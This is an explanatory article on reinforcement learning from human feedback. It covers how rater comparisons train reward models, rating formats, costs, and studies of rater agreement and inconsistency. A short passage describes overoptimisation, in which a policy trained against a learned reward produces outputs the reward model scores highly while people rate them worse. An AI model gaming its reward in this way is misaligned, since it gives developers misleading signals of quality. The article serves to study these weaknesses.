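# Human ratings in the training of AI models, and how reliably they steer it

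## Background: how human ratings enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the developer then adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly with the second. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games. It later became a standard step in building the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

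### Why developers ask people

A language model begins with pretraining, a long stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from an enormous amount of text. Pretraining makes a model fluent, but predicting what comes next on a web page is a different task from answering a question well. To train for good answers, the developer needs a way to measure their quality. A chess program can check who won, but nobody has a formula for measuring how clear an explanation is or how tactful a letter is.

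Formulas that approximate human judgment tend to fail on the output of better models, where they matter most. For years researchers scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with people's choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE matched those choices about 57% of the time for summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the better models they had trained on human feedback.

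The developer could instead collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. But this training penalises a harmless change of synonym in much the same way as an invented fact, and the model learns to copy poor examples along with good ones. Some tasks are also too hard for people to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which a person can hardly steer but can easily watch. With the paper's method, people only need to recognise the behaviour they want. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert likewise writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The case for RLHF depends on this difference in difficulty, so it is weaker where people cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

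### One prompt through the loop

A prompt is the text a person sends to a model, and a response is the model's output. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many responses, and the model gives each possible response a probability. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy, and in RLHF the policy is the model being trained. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

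Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for advice because he is nervous about his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach with a girl the next day. The team first fine-tuned the policy on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and the loop starts from that fine-tuned policy.

1. **Sample.** The developer draws summaries of the post from the policy and may add some from elsewhere. The fine-tuned policy wrote that the man was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days ago, and asked what to bring. The man's own summary mentioned a first date after three years in a relationship, and terror.
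2. **Compare.** A rater, a person who judges responses for training, reads the post and picks the better summary. Suppose she picks the man's own, because the other leaves out that this is a first date. Her choice is one comparison.
3. **Fit the reward model.** The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer. Training pushes its score for the preferred summary above its score for the other, so that the gap between two scores stands for the odds that a rater would choose one over the other. A single comparison teaches it very little. Tens of thousands, spread over many posts, allow it to score summaries that no rater has read.
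4. **Update the policy.** Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score, with no model answer to copy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes in any one update.
5. **Repeat.** The updated policy writes different summaries, raters compare those, and the new comparisons go into a new reward model.

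At the end of the process, the policy's summary of the same post began "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach" and also mentioned that the poster was nervous and excited.

The reward model saves human labour. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, and no developer can pay people to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of what their systems did. But in step 4 the policy is trained to score well on a prediction of what raters would say, and no rater looks at the responses during that step.

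### The training objective

In its common form, the quantity that the developer tries to make as large as possible is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{0}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response that the policy π generates to it, and *r* is the reward model. 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts and the policy's responses, so the first term is the average score.

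The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from π₀, the policy before reinforcement learning began. The distance is measured by KL divergence. For each response, the probability under the trained policy is divided by the probability under π₀, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over responses from the trained policy. A response that is as probable as before incurs no penalty, and one that has become ten times as probable incurs a penalty of about 2.3β, where β is a number the developer chooses.

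Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's responses, because without it the policy would maximize its reward by always giving the single highest-scoring response to a prompt. It also keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are somewhat reliable. The coefficient β controls how far the policy can move from its starting point to raise its score, from barely at all when β is large to almost without limit when it is small.

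The formula does not include the true reward, which is how good a response is by the standard people actually want. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so the developer maximises *r* in the hope that the true reward rises with it.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which they preferred. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with about 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the task's real scoring rule. Human comparisons were half to fully as efficient as artificial ones that followed that rule perfectly. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, however, human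 feedback beat training on the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons in under an hour, although no scoring rule for backflips existed. The researchers, who knew exactly what they wanted, made those comparisons themselves.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language, using a dataset of almost 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on this feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), to summaries people had written for the same posts 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their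 preference rate by about 5%, but raters still preferred the largest feedback-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

Both experiments concerned narrow tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to prompts from OpenAI's customers, which ranged from brainstorming to fiction. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models invented material in 21% of cases,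 compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. To limit this decline, the team added a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict pretraining text.

The comparisons explain only part of the 85%. Imitating the contractors' example answers had already made the model much better than GPT-3, and giving GPT-3 a carefully written prompt reduced the preference for InstructGPT to 71%. But reinforcement learning on the rankings improved the model further. Ouyang and colleagues also tested raters who had produced none of the training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. All three projects are good evidence that comparisons can move a model towards what raters prefer.

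### Human ratings in 2026

Developers now publish less about their methods than OpenAI did in 2022, but human comparisons are still in use. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic states that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing (attempts to provoke bad behaviour). It gives no figures in that paragraph. Anthropic describes the goal of post-training, the training that follows pretraining, as behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document that the company wrote. On that account, the workers' preferences are one means of training the model towards values that Anthropic set.

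OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, synthetic data from other models, and users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings. It has no entry for comparisons or ratings, so it is unclear whether the vendors' data includes any. In a safety overview of the same model, OpenAI lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the places where it improved the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions. People, models or ordinary programs could have done this grading.

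Alternatives to human ratings now matter a good deal. One is an AI rater, a model that judges another model's responses in place of a person. Another is a program that checks the responses. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a correct response can serve as the preferred one and an incorrect response as the rejected one. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can test for that. Neither check measures whether the explanation is clear or the poem is good.

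Cost also discourages the use of human ratings. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human comparisons at around $500,000, typically delivered over six weeks, and many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether. He also writes that the mix of human and AI judgements used in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data with an account of how it was collected. Outsiders therefore have to judge human ratings largely from published experiments, many of them on models much weaker than those now in use.

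### What reliable steering would require

Comparisons can improve a model without steering it dependably. Dependable steering must also cover prompts and behaviours that nobody thought to check, and it requires three things, any of which can fail while the others hold.

The judgements have to be reliable, meaning that another rater, or the same rater a month later, should make the same choice. In the InstructGPT project, the raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, whereas two people picking at random between two responses would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues call their figure quite high given the complexity of the task, and perhaps it is, but two raters would still disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons.

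Ratings must also be valid, meaning that they measure what the developer wants. Raters who always prefer the longer answer agree perfectly but may still be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues report that raters in an earlier summarisation project liked the project's summaries, though its researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon's team responded by giving raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and by constantly checking agreement. This worked for a task where the researchers could decide what a good summary was. InstructGPT's raters had a harder job because they had to guess the intentions of customers they never met. During training they put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what it really cared about.

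A reward model can predict raters' choices well on ordinary responses and still give high scores to some strange ones, and training a policy to maximise the learned reward tends to produce those strange responses. Training past the point where a higher learned reward brings a lower true reward is called overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced it by training a series of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalties weakened, raters at first liked the summaries better. Then their preference fell while the predicted preference stayed high, and with the weakest penalties the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

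## What raters are asked to do

Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and judge how well the chatbot answered. OpenAI internally calls this work Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published on the technology news site 404 Media on 14 September, describes the work based on leaked instruction guides, workplace messages and real prompts.

### A rating task in Project Lily

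The rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads a ChatGPT user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username, but it may include a summary of what the user has asked before and where in the world the user lives. OpenAI first runs the text through a model that removes personal details, but acknowledges that some get through.

Next, the rater writes a sentence saying what she thinks the user wants. She then evaluates the responses, of which there are four, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. She has to point out at least three features that fit or depart from the behaviour OpenAI expects, give each response a score from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and justify her verdict in writing.

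Under an instruction guide that Cox quotes, raters look for responses that show an understanding of the user's intent and are helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". They mark down flattery, emojis, a patronising tone, "AI-speak" and claims to a human life. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Raters should also take extra care with medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources.

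The guide asks for accuracy, but Tom's Hardware reports that raters flag only obvious factual mistakes, and infers that other teams check facts separately. A 7 from Project Lily is therefore decent evidence that a response reads well and addresses the request, but weak evidence that any plausible figures in it are correct.

One contractor told 404 Media that the job pays more than $50 an hour. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that the money comes through Mercor, an AI-training company. The contractor called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict one another. This is one person's account, but inconsistent guidelines would matter for training. If raters were told to favour warmth one week and restraint the next, the same response might earn a 6 and later a 4, and a reward model would be trained on both scores without any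 information that the rule had changed. Even if the guidelines stayed the same, raters would still have to decide where appropriate warmth ends and flattery begins.

### Formats for recording a judgement

Project Lily asks raters for both scores and written criticism, while other projects ask only for a choice. Each format records only part of what the rater thought.

The simplest task is to choose the better of two responses. The rater doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 5 or a 6 means, which helps when a response is hard to grade on its own, such as a poem in Shakespearean style. But her choice does not record how much better the winner was or whether it was good. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong. Some interfaces let the rater declare a tie, but developers usually drop tied pairs when they train the reward model, because the standard method uses only pairs with a winner.

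A rater can also put several responses in order, from best to worst. Each of the *K* responses forms a pair with *K* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice (A with B, and B with A). A full ranking without ties therefore yields

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. Four responses give 6 and nine give 36. To judge those 36 pairs one at a time, a rater would have to read 72 responses instead of nine.

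However, the 36 comparisons are not independent, because a rater who places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C, even if she never compared the two directly. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. They solved this by feeding in all the comparisons from one prompt together.

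A ranking can also hide inconsistent judgments. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI raters, notes that pairwise choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A ranked list cannot record such a circle, which separate comparisons would reveal. The choice between two responses can also depend on which other options are available.

Raters give absolute scores, like those in Project Lily, to one response at a time. These scores can show that all four responses to a prompt are poor, and a developer can compare them across prompts. They are worse at separating responses of similar quality. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for the output of Alpaca-7B, a small language model. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and people gave a large share of them a perfect 7. When two responses both score 7,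 a reward model can't learn from the scores which is better.

Strength-of-preference scales fall between choices and scores. The rater compares two responses and records how much better one is, for instance on five points that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint. According to Lambert, that project and others still reduced the answers to a plain choice before training the reward model, so the recorded strengths were available for analysis but did not affect the reward.

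In a written critique, a rater can explain her judgment, for example by pointing out a wrong date in an otherwise excellent answer, whereas a single score combines the error and the answer's strengths into one number. But critiques take longer to write, and developers need a more complicated procedure to turn them into a training signal.

A rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one, makes raters' reasons easier to count. InstructGPT's raters answered yes or no to questions such as whether a response failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. A rubric shows which requirement a response failed, but it misses any fault its author did not foresee. Someone must also decide how much weight to give each item. Developers now also have AI raters apply rubrics.

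### When the format changes the verdict

Two experiments suggest that these formats do not all measure the same underlying opinion, so the choice among them is not just a matter of convenience.

Bansal and colleagues collected scores for individual responses and, independently, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. They converted the scores into choices, so that a 5 against a 4 became a win for the first response. The converted scores differed from the direct choices in 58% of the 500 pairs judged by people and 59.4% of the 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

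The 58% figure makes the two formats look less consistent than they are. Each comparison could end in a win for either response or a tie, so a tie in one format and a narrow win in the other counted as a mismatch. Mismatches tended to involve responses that raters saw as close in quality. Ordinary disagreement between people may also account for some of them. One person's choices matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. Still, some of the differences followed a pattern. People favoured responses that contained more information when scoring them singly, but gave more weight to accuracy when they saw two side by side.

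In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper from the 2025 CoMeDi workshop, Dsouza and Kovatchev removed one of these difficulties by having the same people work in both formats. They took 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, half concerning helpfulness and half harmlessness, each with two possible responses. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, scored each response from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items reshuffled, the raters chose between the two responses and said whether the better one was a little or much better. Two people judged each item.

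Raters' scores matched their own direct choices 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In the remaining 12%, the rater scored one response higher and then chose the other. People also contradict themselves when they repeat a task in the same format, so the change of format does not explain every reversal.

The same study undercuts a common reason for preferring comparisons, that people find it easier to make them consistently. Two raters picked the same outcome for 59% of pairs when they chose directly, and for 54% when the researchers derived the outcome from scores. The difference almost disappeared after a correction for chance agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, and only about a quarter of the ambiguous items in one format were also ambiguous in the other. Pooling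 the two kinds of label did not raise overall agreement. The researchers conclude that the formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. Their raters were students with deliberately vague instructions, and professionals with a detailed guide might show smaller gaps.

The rating format can also affect which model appears to have improved. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model picked the best of several Alpaca responses to a prompt, and people judged the picks against a reference answer. When people judged by choosing, the choice-trained system's win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than plain Alpaca's, and the score-trained system's was 5.3 points higher. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. That one-point difference is too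 small to mean much, but the choice-trained system's clear lead disappeared, so a developer who trains and tests with the same kind of judgement may overestimate the improvement.

### How instructions define "better"

Dsouza and Kovatchev told their raters to judge "quality" without defining it. A developer who wants particular behaviour has to give more specific instructions, and those written for InstructGPT are the best-known published example.

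In each InstructGPT task, raters first saw the responses one at a time, scored each from 1 to 7 and answered the yes-or-no questions. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt, and the interface encouraged ties where two seemed about equally good. They could skip the task if they couldn't tell what the user wanted.

The instructions for the final evaluation of the models defined three qualities:

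- A helpful response follows the user's intention and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the wording was off. It does not ramble, and it does not assume that "football" means the American game.
- A truthful response does not invent facts or leave a false premise standing. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the premise. Replying that the reason is unclear would mislead.
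- A harmless response does not cause physical, psychological or social harm. It does not denigrate groups of people or give bad real-world advice, and it contains no sexual or violent material that the user did not ask for.

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so the instructions also ranked them. In the final evaluation, raters were usually to put the more truthful and harmless response first. They were to favour the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

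During training, raters were asked to put helpfulness first instead. Suppose a user wants a lively description of a product. One response is lively but describes a feature the product doesn't have, and the other is accurate but dull. A rater following the training rule could reasonably prefer the first. Under the evaluation rule, she would normally prefer the second even if her opinion of the two texts had not changed, unless she thought the error was minor and the gain in helpfulness large.

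Ouyang and colleagues chose this order because putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which raised problems they had not solved. Different applications can tolerate different risks, and the model might also have begun to refuse innocent requests. InstructGPT still made up fewer facts than GPT-3, perhaps because made-up facts usually make an answer less helpful.

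The team also stopped asking raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text. It replaced that question with narrower ones that raters can answer by reading the response, such as whether it contains violent content or denigrates a protected group. The narrower questions miss some harm, since calm and polite text can still help someone do damage.

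Developers also influence the ratings by choosing the raters. OpenAI screened candidates partly on how closely their rankings and their flags for sensitive text matched those of its researchers, with a loose cutoff of 75% agreement on each. The people who passed therefore already tended to agree with the researchers about which responses were better.

InstructGPT's instructions also changed during the project, as the team corrected confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure. Its raters seem to have coped with the changes. They could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and all 19 who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions were clear. More than half of the raters did not reply, though, and contractors may hesitate to criticise a client. Still, the contrast with the complaint from Project Lily suggests that changes to guidelines do less harm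 when raters can ask what the changes mean.

### Time and cost per judgement

Published prices usually cover whole contracts, such as the $500,000 example in the previous section, so the cost of one judgement has to be estimated from pay and working time. The best available figure for working time comes from a Guardian report reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The report describes a woman who rates Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and said the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks.

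Pay varies widely. A freelance journalist told Nieman Lab that most of her projects on Outlier, a platform for AI-training work, averaged $17 to $20 an hour. She reviewed real, anonymised chats and rated the responses with a rubric. At that rate, a ten-minute task costs about $3 in wages, compared with a little over $8 at Project Lily's rate. If the task covers four responses and yields six comparisons, each comparison costs about 50 cents to $1.40. This estimate combines figures from different employers and excludes the vendor's fee and the cost of training raters and checking their work.

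AI raters are far cheaper than human ones. In 2023 Bansal and colleagues paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, or about 1.3 cents each, even though they ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Scores cost about 0.6 cents each. They collected 71,000 AI judgements for training and about 6,000 human ones. They kept the human judgements for analysis and evaluation because collecting more would have cost too much.

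Discarded comparisons make human data even more expensive. Lambert says vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and developers tend to throw out more of the early ones, while both sides are still working out what the instructions mean. Developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. He thinks they have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used for a final model.

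### Choosing which responses to show

A rater can only choose among the responses she is shown, so the developer's selection limits what she can teach the model. If every response to a medical question omits the same warning, she cannot rank them in a way that rewards including it.

Developers generally prefer to show raters responses from the model they are training or a close relative. Models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes, and a reward model needs examples of the kinds it will later have to score. Lambert considers this practice particularly important for effective RLHF. It complicates the timing of a contract, because the developer needs a reasonably good version of the model ready when the raters start, and comparisons of an older model's responses lose value as the model changes. For InstructGPT, most of the responses came from models OpenAI had trained only to imitate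 example answers, and some from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

The gap in quality between the responses matters too. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT responses he was once asked to choose between, which were so close in content that either choice would have been mostly noise. A developer who already has absolute scores can avoid such pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. This produces a clear winner more often, but any errors in the scores carry over to the pairs.

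In conversations with several turns, a developer must also choose whether to collect a judgement on every response or only on the last. If raters judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the response they preferred. This works only if the person who writes the prompts also judges the answers, since the next message depends on the last reply. Lambert asks whether the same person should do both, since people may favour responses that agree with what they have just written, and credits John Schulman, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, with inspiring the question. Having somebody else judge, as Project Lily does, reduces this bias, but the rater then has to guess what the user wanted.

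## How consistently raters judge

Two raters can disagree about which response is better, and one rater can judge the same responses differently a week later. Developers often give some items to several raters to check whether they agree. They seldom show a rater the same item twice, so there is much less evidence on how often raters contradict themselves.

### Two measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It looks better than it should when there are only a few possible answers, because even random choices will often match. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

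$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of responses and pick the same winner in 73 of them. If each picks the left-hand response half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

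Neither number shows how often the raters are right. Estimating that takes further assumptions: that one response in each pair really is better, that both raters find it with the same probability *a*, and that one rater's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. The raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.73$$

which gives *a* ≈ 0.84. Each rater would be right about 84% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because two raters who were usually wrong would agree just as often.

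Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if they give nearly every item the same rating. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of how well AI models detect money laundering, three people checked one step of the reasoning in 28 model answers and were unanimous on 27. Because they passed almost everything, the agreement expected by chance was 97.6%, and kappa (in Fleiss's version, for more than two raters) was −0.01. Kappa is therefore more informative alongside the raw percentage of agreement.

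### Majority votes and shared mistakes

If three raters are each right 84% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. With five raters the figure is about 97%. Stiennon and colleagues saw a smaller gain in their summarisation project, where taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Under the same assumptions, even a flawless rater would have matched them on about 84% of pairs, and the majority of three raters who are each right 84% of the time would have matched them on about 79%. The observed 77% is close to that, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different subsets of the data.

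Voting cannot remove a mistake that raters share. Suppose that in ten of the 100 pairs the worse response contains a confident falsehood that fools every rater, so they agree on all ten and are wrong each time. To reach 73 agreements overall, they must agree on 63 of the other 90 pairs, which puts their accuracy on those pairs at about 82%. Each rater is then right on about 73 of the 100 pairs instead of 84, even though the agreement rate is the same. A majority of three is right on about 82 pairs, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 90. The ten wrong labels will also look like the most reliable in the dataset, because every rater agreed on them.

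### Agreement rates since 2020

Raters in the best-documented early projects agreed with one another on a little under three-quarters of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues reported 72% agreement in their training data, leaving out comparisons in which either rater had no preference. Carelessness among the raters doesn't explain the disagreement, because on summaries from one of the project's models they matched the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers matched one another.

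Some pairs of summaries were harder to judge than others. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. After they discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. It may have risen because discussion drew attention to details that one of them had missed, or because it persuaded some of them to give up a reasonable view.

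Agreement among InstructGPT's training raters was almost the same, at 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues report a higher rate, 77.3%, among the separate raters who tested the model. Those raters had not taken the screening test, so raters evidently did not have to be selected for agreement with the researchers in order to agree with each other. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available chat models, had two people judge each of 119 examples. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, but their agreement on which of two responses was better was 72%, with half credit when only one of them called a tie.

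In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues studied why raters disagree. They had three people re-judge 160 pairs of responses from Anthropic-HH, the comparison dataset that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. The raters explained their choices and could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4), depending on the type of pair. In the groups of pairs with the lowest agreement, Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the disputes to different thresholds for calling a response good enough, 29% to different criteria, 28% to questions of taste, such as where to go on holiday, and only 2% to plain mistakes.

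Plain mistakes were common elsewhere in the dataset, though. Yeh and colleagues scored the original pairs with eight highly rated reward models, and in 7% of cases all eight gave the higher score to the response that the original rater had rejected. When the three new raters also agreed with the models, the cause was a labelling error 64% of the time. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a response that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed over one that recommended a bed and toys. In about a quarter of the dataset, no more than three of the eight models agreed with the human label. This is weaker evidence of error, because reward models are also trained on preference data and can share its faults.

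There is no clear sign that agreement has improved since. In 2025, Dsouza and Kovatchev's student raters picked the same outcome for 59% of pairs. In *RideWay* (2026), a test of how efficiently AI agents use tools, two people rating independently agreed on 78.3% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.66, but they judged only 23 pairs.

Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *AMLworld-Compact*, a researcher in natural language processing and two anti-money-laundering practitioners rated answers using the same rubric. On a step called "Match", the researcher passed 54% of the answers, the senior practitioner 68% and the junior one 96%, for a kappa of 0.10. The researcher failed an answer if it cleared a transaction that was in fact illicit, while the practitioners gave credit for spotting the right warning signs regardless of the final verdict. Both readings of the rubric are sensible, and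 one more sentence in it might have resolved the disagreement.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared the labels of a non-expert, one of the project's own researchers, with those of a professional annotation team. Working separately on 90 astronomy items, they gave the same label only 41–44% of the time, for a kappa of 0.17. The paper treats this as its most consequential number, because it leaves no settled human answer to test an AI rater against. All three of these 2026 projects used people to evaluate models, on a small number of items, so they are poor guides to the professional raters who produce training data, about whom developers now publish little.

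### When the same rater judges twice

Two raters can agree even when neither has a settled opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to argue that many ratings do not record a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost random replies. Such replies are called non-attitudes. People give them when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

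A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the information is identical. The raters in the previous section who scored one response higher and then chose the other may have formed their judgements in a similar way.

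Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets where the same person had rated very similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

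These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, so in the others a rater may have had good reason to change the score. An appendix to the paper also counts 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and finds 55% of them inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% of 683 pairs. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was worse than the other. Roughly 100 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were score differences in the direction the researchers considered correct.

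In 44 cases from PRISM, a rater scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | Explanation | Cases | Example, with the same rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no opinion to report | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
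| Constructed preference | The rater judged by whatever stood out that time | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater had a real view that was still forming | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

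The table cannot show how common behaviour like the greeting example is, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also sorted the cases themselves, and acknowledge that other people might sort them differently. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a reasonable preference that would explain it. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks or similar messages fell into that category, largely because of how it was defined. Ratings from a bored rater who dragged a slider to the wrong place would also have been classed as non-attitudes. Both datasets also use long numerical scales, and a rater whose idea of a 50 drifts from day to day might still make the same choice every time between two responses.

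The test of wording in PluriHarms is less affected by selection. Three of its seven pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart in 47 of 281 cases (17%). One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, raters scored the first wording about 15 points higher, so a larger panel would not have removed the effect. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, but in 8% of cases raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the other. A single researcher decided which prompts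 were equivalent and which were worse.

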